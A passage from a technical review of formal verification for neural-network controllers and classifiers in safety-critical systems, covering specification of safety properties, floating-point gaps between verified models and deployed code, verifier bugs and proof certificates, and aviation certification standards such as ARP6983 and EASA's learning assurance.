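The result covers unlimited time, which reachability analysis usually cannot do. But the theorem counts only drug from the controller's doses. Drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is then left out of the total. This gap looks easy to close, since the older drug also declines, but Rocq could not have revealed it, because it checks only whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, not whether it states the property the engineers wanted. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections by drip because the gut barely absorbs it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

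Researchers have derived requirements for aircraft in a similar way. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a control rule already proved safe. A verifier looks for a state in which the network breaks the rule, and if none exists, the safety proof also applies to the network. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Sydney Katz, Julian and Strong, 2021) uses a model of the aircraft's motion to work out which outputs are safe, and obtains a probability of safety instead of a yes-or-no answer.

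### What each kind of property excludes

| Property | Example | What it excludes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bound | The dose stays below a limit that depends on the reading | An overdose ordered by the network | An overdose after a false reading; underdosing |
| Monotonicity | A higher glucose reading never lowers the dose | Less insulin for higher glucose | Doses that are all ten times too large |
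| Local robustness | Slight changes to a photograph never change its label | A change of label near that photograph | A wrong label there; anything elsewhere |
| System-level distance | The car stays 2 metres from every obstacle | Every collision in the modelled traffic | Collisions in situations the model omits |
| Error rate in a scenario | The car misses under 1 percent of pedestrians in low sun | A higher rate, with the stated confidence | The remaining misses; scenarios nobody listed |

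The last row rests on tests, so it excludes a high rate only statistically and excludes no single accident.

Monotonicity is the only property in the table that always compares two runs of a network. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, describes how Vidot and colleagues checked it on ReLU networks for a safety-critical avionics system. They mapped the regions where monotonicity holds, fails everywhere or fails in part. An engineer can use such a map to restrict the network to the regions where monotonicity holds.

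Writing such requirements correctly is harder than it looks. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on simulated patients to predict glucose half an hour ahead. Its typical error was 3 mg/dL, well within their limit of 12. They then expressed what doctors know about glucose as formulas, and a verifier found that the network violated every one.

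Some of the formulas are also questionable. "Insulin lowers glucose" became, roughly, "if some dose is large enough, some predicted glucose value is below a threshold". A network that ignores insulin and always predicts low values would satisfy this formula. The actual requirement compares two predictions, one with more insulin than the other. Two other requirements, that insulin takes time to act and that its concentration peaks after a certain time, became the same formula.

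### Local robustness as a safety property

A classifier that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is locally robust around every picture, at any radius. If a network mistakes a child for a shadow, a robustness proof around that image shows that the network will make the same mistake on slightly different images of the child. This is worse than an unstable mistake, because the network won't recover when the image changes slightly.

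One remedy is to require the correct label as well, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) does in its definition. The classifier that never detects a pedestrian then fails on every picture that contains one. But if 99 percent of the test pictures contain none, its certified accuracy is still 99 percent. Engineers would have to report certified accuracy separately for pictures with pedestrians, which amounts to measuring an error rate in one scenario.

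Requiring robustness everywhere does not work either. Any picture can be turned into any other through a chain of small steps, each within the radius. If no step may change the label, only a classifier that gives every picture the same label passes. Researchers who want a global property therefore weaken it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) limits how far the outputs may move when the input moves slightly, anywhere in the input space. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, mention another version that allows the label to change near a boundary between classes.

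The radius can also be too large. Suppose a pedestrian at dusk is 10 brightness levels darker than the road behind. Raising the pedestrian's pixels by 5 levels and lowering the road's by 5 makes the pedestrian vanish. A network that is robust at a radius of 5/255 must still classify the image as "pedestrian", even though it now shows an empty road. The certified-training benchmarks use radii of up to 8/255.

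Whether a change should matter also depends on the task. Wing points out that a network for finding cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, while a network for inspecting new cars at the factory should not.

### What robustness can contribute

Defenders of robustness usually say that it is only one part of a wider argument. This defence is convincing when a network has few inputs. If a network has five inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, about 100,000 regions of radius 0.05 cover every possible input. If engineers confirm that the network's answer at the centre of each region is right and prove robustness around it, they know the network is right everywhere except in regions where the correct answer changes. For a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and a radius of two brightness levels, the same method needs more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ regions.

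Engineers also need robustness when the size of the disturbance is known. If a sensor is accurate to within half a degree, they can take the radius from its data sheet, and the proof fills a specific gap in the safety argument. Newcomb and Ochoa describe how Pal and colleagues do this for networks that process time-series data. They take the set of all readings that the sensor noise allows, pass it through the network, and compare the possible outputs with permitted bounds.

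A failed proof is also informative. If an invisible change to an image of a stop sign makes the network classify it as something else, the network is relying on something other than the sign's visible shape. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs that are not in the data, so somebody has to specify it.

In image recognition, robustness is a defence against deliberate tampering and a useful warning sign, but it does not show that a car will detect a pedestrian.

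### Lighting, rotation and other changes with a meaning

Wing would rather verify robustness to changes that are meaningful for the task, such as rotating or darkening a picture. Darkening is easier to verify. When a picture darkens evenly, each pixel value x becomes (1 − b)x, so the problem has one unknown input, b, instead of thousands. A verifier can then let b range from 0 to 0.5, even though halving the brightness changes a white pixel by 128 levels. Rotation also has one unknown, the angle, but each pixel's value follows a complicated curve as the picture turns, and the verifier has to bound that curve.

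Newcomb and Ochoa describe DeepCert, a tool by Paterson and colleagues that uses constraints to link each original pixel to its changed value and to a limit on the change. The verifier Marabou then decides whether any change within the limit makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. Such a proof is only as realistic as the formula for the change. Uniform darkening, for example, leaves out the headlights, long shadows and extra camera noise of real dusk. The camera movements in the MetaRoom benchmark are more realistic but tiny.

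### Specifications from behaviour

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose inferring "likely" specifications from how a system behaves, mainly for use in testing. A specification inferred from the network's own behaviour would allow the network's mistakes, so the network would satisfy it without being any safer.

An older system that engineers already trust is a better source of properties. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a trial in which six adults spent a week with an artificial pancreas whose small neural network replaced a conventional control algorithm. In a later analysis, 99 percent of the network's small doses differed from the algorithm's by less than 0.032 units, and none differed while glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose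 by 50 mg/dL, one such difference changes glucose by at most 1.6 mg/dL. If the network gave twelve doses an hour and they all differed in the same direction, the effect could reach 19 mg/dL in an hour, so limiting the difference in each dose is not enough.

This analysis proved nothing about the cases it did not check. A proof would have to show that the two controllers agree to within a stated margin for every input. Cordeiro and colleagues list this property, called equivalence, for pairs of networks. But VNN-LIB, the format most verifiers use for properties, cannot refer to two networks at once.

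### Properties of internal features

A network turns an image's thousands of pixels into a smaller set of numbers that describe the image more abstractly. Engineers could state properties about those numbers instead of the pixels. SEVIN, by Parameshwaran and Wang, learns a compact description of the images that an image-based controller receives, then runs α,β-CROWN on ranges of that description. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, this reduces the number of inputs and the computation the proof requires. The proof covers only images that the learned description can express, and nobody has verified the description itself.

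In another study from their review, Cheng (2021) builds a runtime monitor for perception networks. It records the values of selected neurons on the training data and encloses them in one set. If a new image produces values outside the set, the monitor raises an alarm, which guarantees that no training image was close to the new one. This guarantee applies to the monitor, and the network may still be wrong about an image that raises no alarm. A monitor built this way can also raise many false alarms, so Cheng proposes a second construction.

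A requirement such as "if the network has internally represented a person, the car brakes" would be more ambitious. Engineers would first have to establish which neurons represent a person, which they could do only with labelled examples. Labelling those examples would raise the same problem of defining a pedestrian, and retraining could move the feature to other neurons. VNN-LIB also has no way to state properties of internal neurons.

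### Convenience or hazard

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* says that most verification research considers local robustness, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* calls it the most widely studied property. Neither supports this with a count of papers. Newcomb and Ochoa review 46 studies but sort them by method and application, not by property. Their summaries mention robustness to altered or noisy inputs in at least eight of the studies, while 16 studies concern controllers or policies from reinforcement learning. But their search required terms such as "safety-critical", so it probably favoured researchers who start from a hazard. Local robustness may dominate work on verification algorithms more than work on particular machines.

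Local robustness is popular because it is easy to specify. A proper specification would cover exactly the inputs that a network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that such a set usually has no mathematical definition. Researchers substitute small regions around the training examples. Defining these regions takes only a data set and a radius, so anyone can compare two verifiers without consulting an expert in the network's field of use, such as a pilot or a doctor.

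Elsewhere the tools have plainly shaped the property:

- *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) wanted to limit the change in output in proportion to the change in input. Marabou could not handle the distance between inputs in the formula, so the researchers set one fixed limit for each region, which is a weaker requirement.
- *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) concerns a space application that first turns its data into histograms and then classifies anomalies with two networks. The proofs cover small changes to the histograms. They do not by themselves cover small changes to the raw data.
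- Bagheri and colleagues narrowed their ranges and thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. Their smaller network predicted a high enough rise after a meal when every earlier reading was exactly 180, but not when the readings could vary between 180 and 183.

Engineers can safely prove a more convenient property than the one they need if it is stronger. Sirman and colleagues also had to change their requirement, because Marabou could not handle the original inequality soundly. They replaced it with two stricter inequalities and proved in Rocq that these imply the original. The drone researchers had to use a weaker property instead. A counterexample to it also disproves the stronger property, but a proof of it does not establish the stronger one.

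Hazards have guided the choice of properties mainly in systems whose inputs are physical quantities. Cordeiro and colleagues credit the ACAS Xu properties to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Genin and colleagues computed which vertical accelerations are safe in each small region of an encounter between aircraft, and checked that a trained controller stays within them. Engineers who build such controllers have little reason to verify only robustness. When the input comes from a camera, as in the braking example, engineers can derive a requirement from the hazard but cannot yet prove that a network meets it.

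## Whether a proof about the model holds for the deployed software

Even if engineers choose the right property and a verifier proves it, the proof is about a mathematical function that calculates with unlimited precision. The car runs a program on a chip. Several steps lie between the two:

1. Developers train the network in a software framework such as PyTorch.
2. They export it to a file, often in a format called ONNX, and the verifier reads the file.
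3. A compiler or library turns the file into code for a particular chip.
4. The chip runs the code on inputs that other software has prepared.
5. The company later retrains the network, updates the library or changes the chip.

### Errors in the exported file and its inputs

One way to export a network is to run it once and record its operations in a file. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, point out that the recording can miss any operation that this run did not use. Suppose a car's network brightens dark pictures before it classifies them, and the engineers record it on a daytime picture. The file has no brightening step. If the car runs the original program, a proof about the file does not cover the network's behavior at night. If the car runs the file, the proof applies, but the engineers may have tested the original program instead.

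George and colleagues also list ordinary programming errors that alter a network without stopping it, such as the wrong padding at the edges of an image or a layer left in training mode. Preparing the inputs incorrectly has a similar effect. A verifier might prove robustness for pixel values between 0 and 1, while the car's software supplies values between 0 and 255. The program still runs and the proof is still correct, but nearly every real input lies outside the region that the proof covers.

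All of these errors can occur without an attacker. Engineers can easily catch many of them by running the same pictures through the training framework and the finished car software and comparing the outputs. A comparison that used only daytime pictures, however, would miss the lost brightening step.

### Addition that depends on order

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), it can represent only even whole numbers.

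Suppose the last step of a network adds the numbers 16,777,216, 1 and 1, and the car brakes if the total exceeds 16,777,216.

- One machine adds from left to right. The format has no 16,777,217, so the machine rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216. The second 1 disappears in the same way, and the car does not brake.
- Another machine adds the two ones first. It then adds 2 to 16,777,216 and gets 16,777,218, which the format does contain. The car brakes.

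Both machines follow the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic. Chips with many parallel units often split a long sum into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the library, the processor and the number of pictures in a batch. Most networks do not add numbers so different in size, so the results usually differ only in the last few digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers are added first.

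A careful verifier can still be wrong about the first machine. If the verifier adds the ones first, it gets exactly 16,777,218 and has no rounding error to allow for. It therefore proves that the car always brakes, which is true of the mathematical sum. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls such a verifier theoretically sound but not practically sound. More digits would not help, because the verifier would still be computing a different sum from the first machine.

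Rounding can also break a property when the order of operations is fixed. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375, and a number about three millionths larger gives 0.93749994. A proof that the network is monotonic would therefore not hold for the compiled code, though the violation is only 6 × 10⁻⁸. Larger numerical errors in conventional software have caused accidents, and Manino and colleagues mention the loss of a 370-million-dollar rocket and an air-defence missile failure that led to soldiers' deaths.

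### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can defeat a verifier. They trained networks to be robust on handwritten digits and small photographs, and checked them with the complete verifier MIPVerify. They ran the networks with five PyTorch implementations of the same layer type, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. For each implementation, they looked for pairs of nearly identical images that the network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled out such pairs. They found these pairs by adjusting an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove it robust, so the failures occur at the limit of what the verifier can prove. They also showed that the task is easier for an attacker who can choose the weights, and defeated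 CROWN, an incomplete verifier, by doing so.

Szász and colleagues built networks to behave differently depending on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of its operations. One network classified 98.11 percent of test digits correctly in some environments and 0.11 percent in others. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, it failed when it received one image at a time and worked when it received ten at a time. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images.

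| What triggers the bad behaviour | Configurations that detected it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, easiest case | 10 | 0 |
| Order of addition, harder case | 4 | 6 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 | 10 |
| Precision | 0 | 10 |

The verifiers included MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, a component of the tool that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the harder case to luck, because those tools happened to compute wider ranges or to add in a different order. The hardest case is less alarming than it looks in the table, because none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered the bad behaviour. The verifiers missed a possible failure that nobody had observed.

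### How much rounding matters without an attacker

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the problem on ordinary networks. His starting point was a formally verified program by Tobler and colleagues that issues robustness certificates. It computes a number L that limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is m and the input may change by a distance of ε, the network is robust when

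m > L·ε for every other class.

The program calculates in exact fractions, but its guarantee assumes that the network does too. Murray searched for false certificates on three ordinary networks that classify digits, clothing and small photographs. He found none among the test images at the radii normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3. False certificates existed at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. When he ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, these radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. Such a search can miss failures, but the result at the normal radii is not surprising, because L is a generous limit and most images pass the test by a wide margin.

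Murray then altered the weights of the digit network to amplify its rounding errors about a million times. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. This time the search disproved 24 of the certificates. For the photograph network, it disproved 370, or 7.9 percent.

The risk from rounding therefore depends heavily on who supplied the weights. If engineers trained the network themselves and run it in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is probably less of a threat than a wrong padding rule or pixel range, and far less than a wrong model of traffic. If they downloaded or bought the network, they cannot assume that its rounding errors are small. Jia and Rinard describe a case in which a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network.

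Rounding also matters when a property barely holds. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found for the first time that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property on the organisers' machine, and then also accepting those that came within one millionth of violating it. The second rule raised the number of incorrect results on the regular benchmarks from 62 to 495. All 433 additional incorrect results were claimed proofs, 382 of them from one tool, SobolBox. Some of these proofs may be correct in exact arithmetic, but an engineer could not rely on them for a real machine.

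### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the mathematical network, and other tools do not always expose the error. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No competing verifier could refute any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to expose such errors. They trained 26 small networks to make a mistake at chosen points and resist attack everywhere else. After they removed the mistakes that strong attacks could find, 206 problems with known counterexamples remained, so any proof of one of these problems had to be false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned 10 false proofs in one configuration, and the 2023 version of Marabou returned 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned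 none, but neither could handle the benchmark's transformers.

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which handled layers that average neighbouring pixels as if the averaging window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed this error. An engineer who had checked one tool's result with the other would have seen two matching false proofs. Agreement between verifiers is good evidence only if they share little code. Zhou and colleagues did not find the cause of Marabou's errors, though Marabou's developers suspected the connection to an external solver.

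### Proofs that a small program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature verifier as close to infeasible, because such verifiers are large, complicated programs. Researchers therefore prefer to check each written-out proof, or certificate, with a much smaller program.

The two-ReLU network from earlier sections is small enough to show how this works. Its output is y = h₁ + h₂, and its inputs lie between −1 and 1. To prove that y never reaches 3.1, suppose that it does. Four conditions would then have to hold together:

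2h₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2

2h₂ − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2

x₁ ≤ 1

−h₁ − h₂ ≤ −3.1

The first two conditions are the straight-line bounds on the ReLUs, multiplied by two. The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 2, 2. The checker confirms that none of them is negative, multiplies each condition by its multiplier and adds the results. Everything on the left cancels, leaving 0 ≤ −0.2, which is impossible, so y never reaches 3.1. If the verifier has split the problem into branches, it supplies a list for each branch, and the checker also confirms that the branches cover every case.

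Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time needed to check them grows only in proportion to the size of the conditions and the certificate. The checker can also use exact fractions, so its own rounding errors cannot make it accept a false proof.

Certificates can be large because verifiers record many facts that the final proof does not need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for removing these facts. The best method makes proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cuts checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but adds 7 to 20 percent to verification time.

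Engineers who demand certificates also have fewer verifiers to choose from. Some verifiers save time by analysing a simplified network instead of the original, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that existing proof-producing tools do not support this. It proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that the simplified network has the property, and the second shows that the simplified network's possible outputs include all those of the original.

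The checker must also be reliable. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors of its own. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports a first checker written in a language in which its developers could also prove it correct.

A checked certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but it does not show that the proof holds for what the car's chip computes. The four conditions above describe h₁ and h₂ in exact arithmetic, and the chip will round them.

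### Fixed software or whole numbers

Engineers can keep the library, compiler settings, chip and batch size the same, and make the program add numbers in a set order. Szász and colleagues show that a proof by bound propagation then also holds for the deployed network, if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. A set order usually makes a parallel chip slower. Before installing a library update, even one that closes a security hole, the company has to check that the arithmetic is unchanged. It may also have to repeat the proofs when the chip goes out of production.

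A verifier that covered every possible order would avoid these restrictions. Continental (2026), a car-parts company that works with the University of Szeged on this problem, reports in slides that the team has built a verifier that can handle changes of order. The results were still unpublished in February 2026.

Whole numbers avoid the problem in another way. In integer arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 is 16,777,218 in any order, provided that no sum exceeds the largest number the chip can hold. Engineers can rule out such an overflow by calculating the largest possible total. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 of them. The first layer of a network for CIFAR-10 photographs adds at most 3,072 products per neuron. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks because their integer arithmetic gives the same result in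 any order.

If the deployed software uses a quantised network, the proof has to be about that network, because rounding the weights to 8 bits changes the function far more than floating-point errors do. Quantisation may also reduce accuracy and make proofs harder.

### A margin for rounding

If the deployed network's output can differ from the exact one by at most δ, engineers who need y ≤ 3 can prove y ≤ 3 − δ instead. Murray adds such a margin to the robustness test, which becomes

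m > L·ε + E,

where E limits the effect of rounding on the lead, both for the original image and for every image within the radius. The check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop.

The margin has to cover the worst-case rounding error, which for a sum of n products is at most about n·u times the total size of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, so the limit for 3,072 products is about 0.02 percent of that total. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit is 150 percent, which is too large to be useful. The table gives the share of test images or other test inputs that Murray could certify.

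| Task | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case margin | Margin with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST, 62 classes) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Particle-physics events (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the margin. The photographs lose most because their pixel values are large compared with the change the certificate covers. The network for letters and digits has the same architecture and loses little. Running the deployed network in 64-bit arithmetic would eliminate the loss, but it takes more memory and usually more time.

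Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory also assumes the chip keeps extremely small numbers, but TensorFlow, another common framework, replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray also worked out the theory for that case but did not check it in Rocq. Engineers who use such a margin still need to know how their software rounds.

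### Verifying the code that runs

Engineers can also try to verify the source code of the compiled program, since ONNX files leave out much of how the program will calculate. Conventional software verifiers can reason about floating-point numbers, and engineers already use them on industrial programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer in 11 percent of cases, a wrong one in 3 percent, and none in the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Most of the tools had improved greatly after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, so the results may get better, but this method is not yet ready for use in a safety argument.

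George and colleagues instead built TorchLean, which lets developers write a network in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and use that single definition to train, run and verify it. This removes the export step for networks written in Lean, but developers have to give up their usual tools or import their networks with care. TorchLean can calculate with exact numbers for proofs and rounded ones for execution, and it checks results from outside verifiers before accepting them. The proofs don't cover the fast routines for graphics processors, so engineers still have to trust those routines.

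### Verification after each update

Engineers have to repeat their proofs after retraining. They sometimes have to repeat them even when the weights stay the same, because an update to the library, compiler or chip can invalidate a proof that depends on the order of the arithmetic. To avoid running an unverified version, engineers can store a digital fingerprint of the verified file and program the car to reject any file that does not match. The fingerprint covers only that file, so they need similar records for the library and the software that prepares the inputs.

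Verifying a small network, such as one for ACAS Xu, takes little enough computation that engineers could repeat it for every release, but they would also have to repeat the tests of the whole system, which may take much longer.

A proof about one network can sometimes be extended to a modified version if the original satisfies the property with some margin. Suppose the old network provably keeps its output at least 0.05 below a limit, and engineers prove that the new network's output never differs from the old one's by more than 0.01. The new output then stays at least 0.04 below the limit, so they don't have to repeat the original proof. This works best for small changes, such as rounding the weights to fewer digits. It requires a verifier that can compare two networks, which the usual format for specifying properties does not allow, and after ordinary retraining the difference may exceed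 the margin.

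## What standards and approval bodies accept as evidence

A public authority has to approve a new flight computer before an airline can put it into service, even if the manufacturer has a proof of its safety. The authority's staff did not design the computer and cannot repeat years of tests, so both sides rely on standards that specify in advance what evidence the manufacturer should provide. The European aviation regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Two standards organisations, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, write guidelines that manufacturers can follow to satisfy regulators.

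### Why the existing guidelines do not fit

Conventional aviation software has to be traceable. Engineers refine the requirements step by step into code, and at each step they show which requirement the result serves. Goodloe adds that they follow conservative coding rules. For example, a program may not request extra memory while it runs, because engineers could no longer be sure that it would never run out.

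Suppose one line of a fuel system's code closes a valve when the tank is 95 percent full. The engineers can show a reviewer which requirement the line comes from. If they can't, the line may do something nobody intended. A neural network that does the same job might contain a weight of 0.37, and no requirement determines that it should be 0.37 rather than 0.36.

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on this problem in 2019. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), outlines what a new standard would need. In slides presented to the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, in August 2025, the committee said that people cannot directly understand the design of a complex learned model or trace its details back to what the aircraft needs.

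### The draft aviation standard

The committee has drafted a single document, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) describe its seventh draft.

Developers have to verify a *machine learning constituent*, which consists of one or more learned models and the data processing those models need. Developers are therefore also responsible for errors in preparing the inputs, such as a wrong pixel range.

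Requirements for the machine-learning constituent's performance and data come from the system around it. Developers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they identify what happens to the aircraft if a function fails. The result determines a development assurance level, which ranges from A for the worst effects to E for no effect. That level determines which objectives the developers must meet and which records they must produce.

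The first issue of the standard covers only levels up to C, with corresponding maximum levels for air traffic control. The table shows what this excludes, using the usual limits for large airliners and hours calculated from the 3/p rule at 95 percent confidence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Draft standard applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
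| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | No |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | No |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Yes |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Yes |

Engineers don't normally demonstrate these rates for software by testing, but the ceiling happens to be near the limit of what testing could show. Three hundred copies of the software running in simulators would complete 300,000 hours in about six weeks. SAE International and EUROCAE explain the ceiling more generally, as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

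The committee also restricts how the network learns. Developers must use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and training must end before the system goes into service. A network that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the engineers tested.

### A landing aid at two levels

Suppose a network uses camera images to guide an airliner to a runway. In clear weather the pilots can see the runway, so a wrong indication might distract them and lead to a second approach. A hazard assessment could classify that as major, which means level C. In fog the same error could cause a crash, so the developers could not use the draft standard, even though the network is the same.

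Suppose the clear-weather version makes one approach per flight hour. The level C limit then allows one dangerous approach in 100,000, and 300,000 approaches without a dangerous one would support a claim that the system meets that limit. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of flying or simulation. The engineers would have to spread the approaches across the runways, weather and light in which the system will operate, and would need more approaches to establish a rate for each scenario.

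A conventional monitor could reduce the number of approaches needed. If it compares the network's guidance with satellite navigation and stops nine dangerous errors out of ten, the network may fail ten times as often, and 30,000 approaches are enough. The engineers would then also need evidence that the monitor stops that share of errors, including in the conditions that confuse the network. Proof would contribute less for the network, because its input is a camera image, but could still cover the monitor, whose inputs are a few positions and distances.

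Aviation's existing guidelines for whole systems allow engineers to assign a lower assurance level to one component if an independent component protects against its failure. In principle, the Simplex design could therefore let a level C network work within a more critical function, protected by a conventional guard that meets the higher level. However, the committee intends to limit how developers integrate learned components, so this option may be narrower in practice than it is for conventional software.

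### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA uses a W instead, whose middle covers preparing data, training the model and verifying the result. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explains that it does this because a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it.

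EASA funded a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which, according to EASA, sought methods to assess whether data are representative, whether a model is robust, and whether its generalisation can be guaranteed. A generalisation guarantee limits how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its developers' data. Such guarantees usually assume that both come from the same distribution, so they are of little use if the data are not representative, for example if a model meant for snowy airports was tested only at dry ones.

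The paper for Asian and Pacific regulators also lists questions that an authority might ask a manufacturer. They relate to all four verification targets. The table gives EASA's questions in shorter form, and its other columns suggest what would answer them.

| Question | Target | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What risk does the system introduce, and how does the evidence relate to the safety assessment? | Whole system | Hazard analysis, closed-loop simulation |
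| Does the model perform well enough, generalise and withstand disturbances? | Network | Independent test data, and proofs if it has few inputs |
| Does the validation cover normal, abnormal and edge cases? | Each scenario | A scenario catalogue with results for every entry |
| Can people realistically notice an error and override the system? | Guard, here a person | Trials with pilots or controllers |
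| How will the operator detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour? | Performance in use | Monitoring, incident records |

None of these questions requires a particular method. A manufacturer with a remaining-life estimator, like the networks Collins Aerospace supplied to the verification competition, could answer part of the second question with proofs. But an authority would presumably also want to know about the properties the verifiers refuted.

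### Demands that rise with authority

EASA scales its demands in two ways. As with conventional systems, they rise with the harm a failure could do. They also rise with how much the system decides for itself:

- At Level 0, it gathers and analyses information that does not feed into decisions.
- At Level 1, it assists people, for example by suggesting a course of action.
- At Level 2, it takes decisions or acts, and people oversee it.
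- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention.

The second scale matters because a person who must approve every action acts as a guard. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust the system too much or too little. If the landing aid only displays guidance, it is a Level 1 system, and the pilots protect the aircraft only if they keep looking out of the window.

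In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects to approve no Level 2 system before 2035 and no system whose decisions people cannot override until 2050. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would prefer not to allow such approvals at present. It wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers and cautions against rules that could give an AI system even limited authority where safety is critical.

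EASA proposes different treatment for software tools that help engineers or mechanics. An AI-based tool may need no qualification under the proposal if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Suppose a learned tool recommends which parts of an engine to inspect. If a mechanic inspects every part anyway, a bad recommendation only wastes time. But if the mechanic skips the parts the tool leaves out, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk. The same reasoning supports using the small proof checkers described earlier.

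### What is in force

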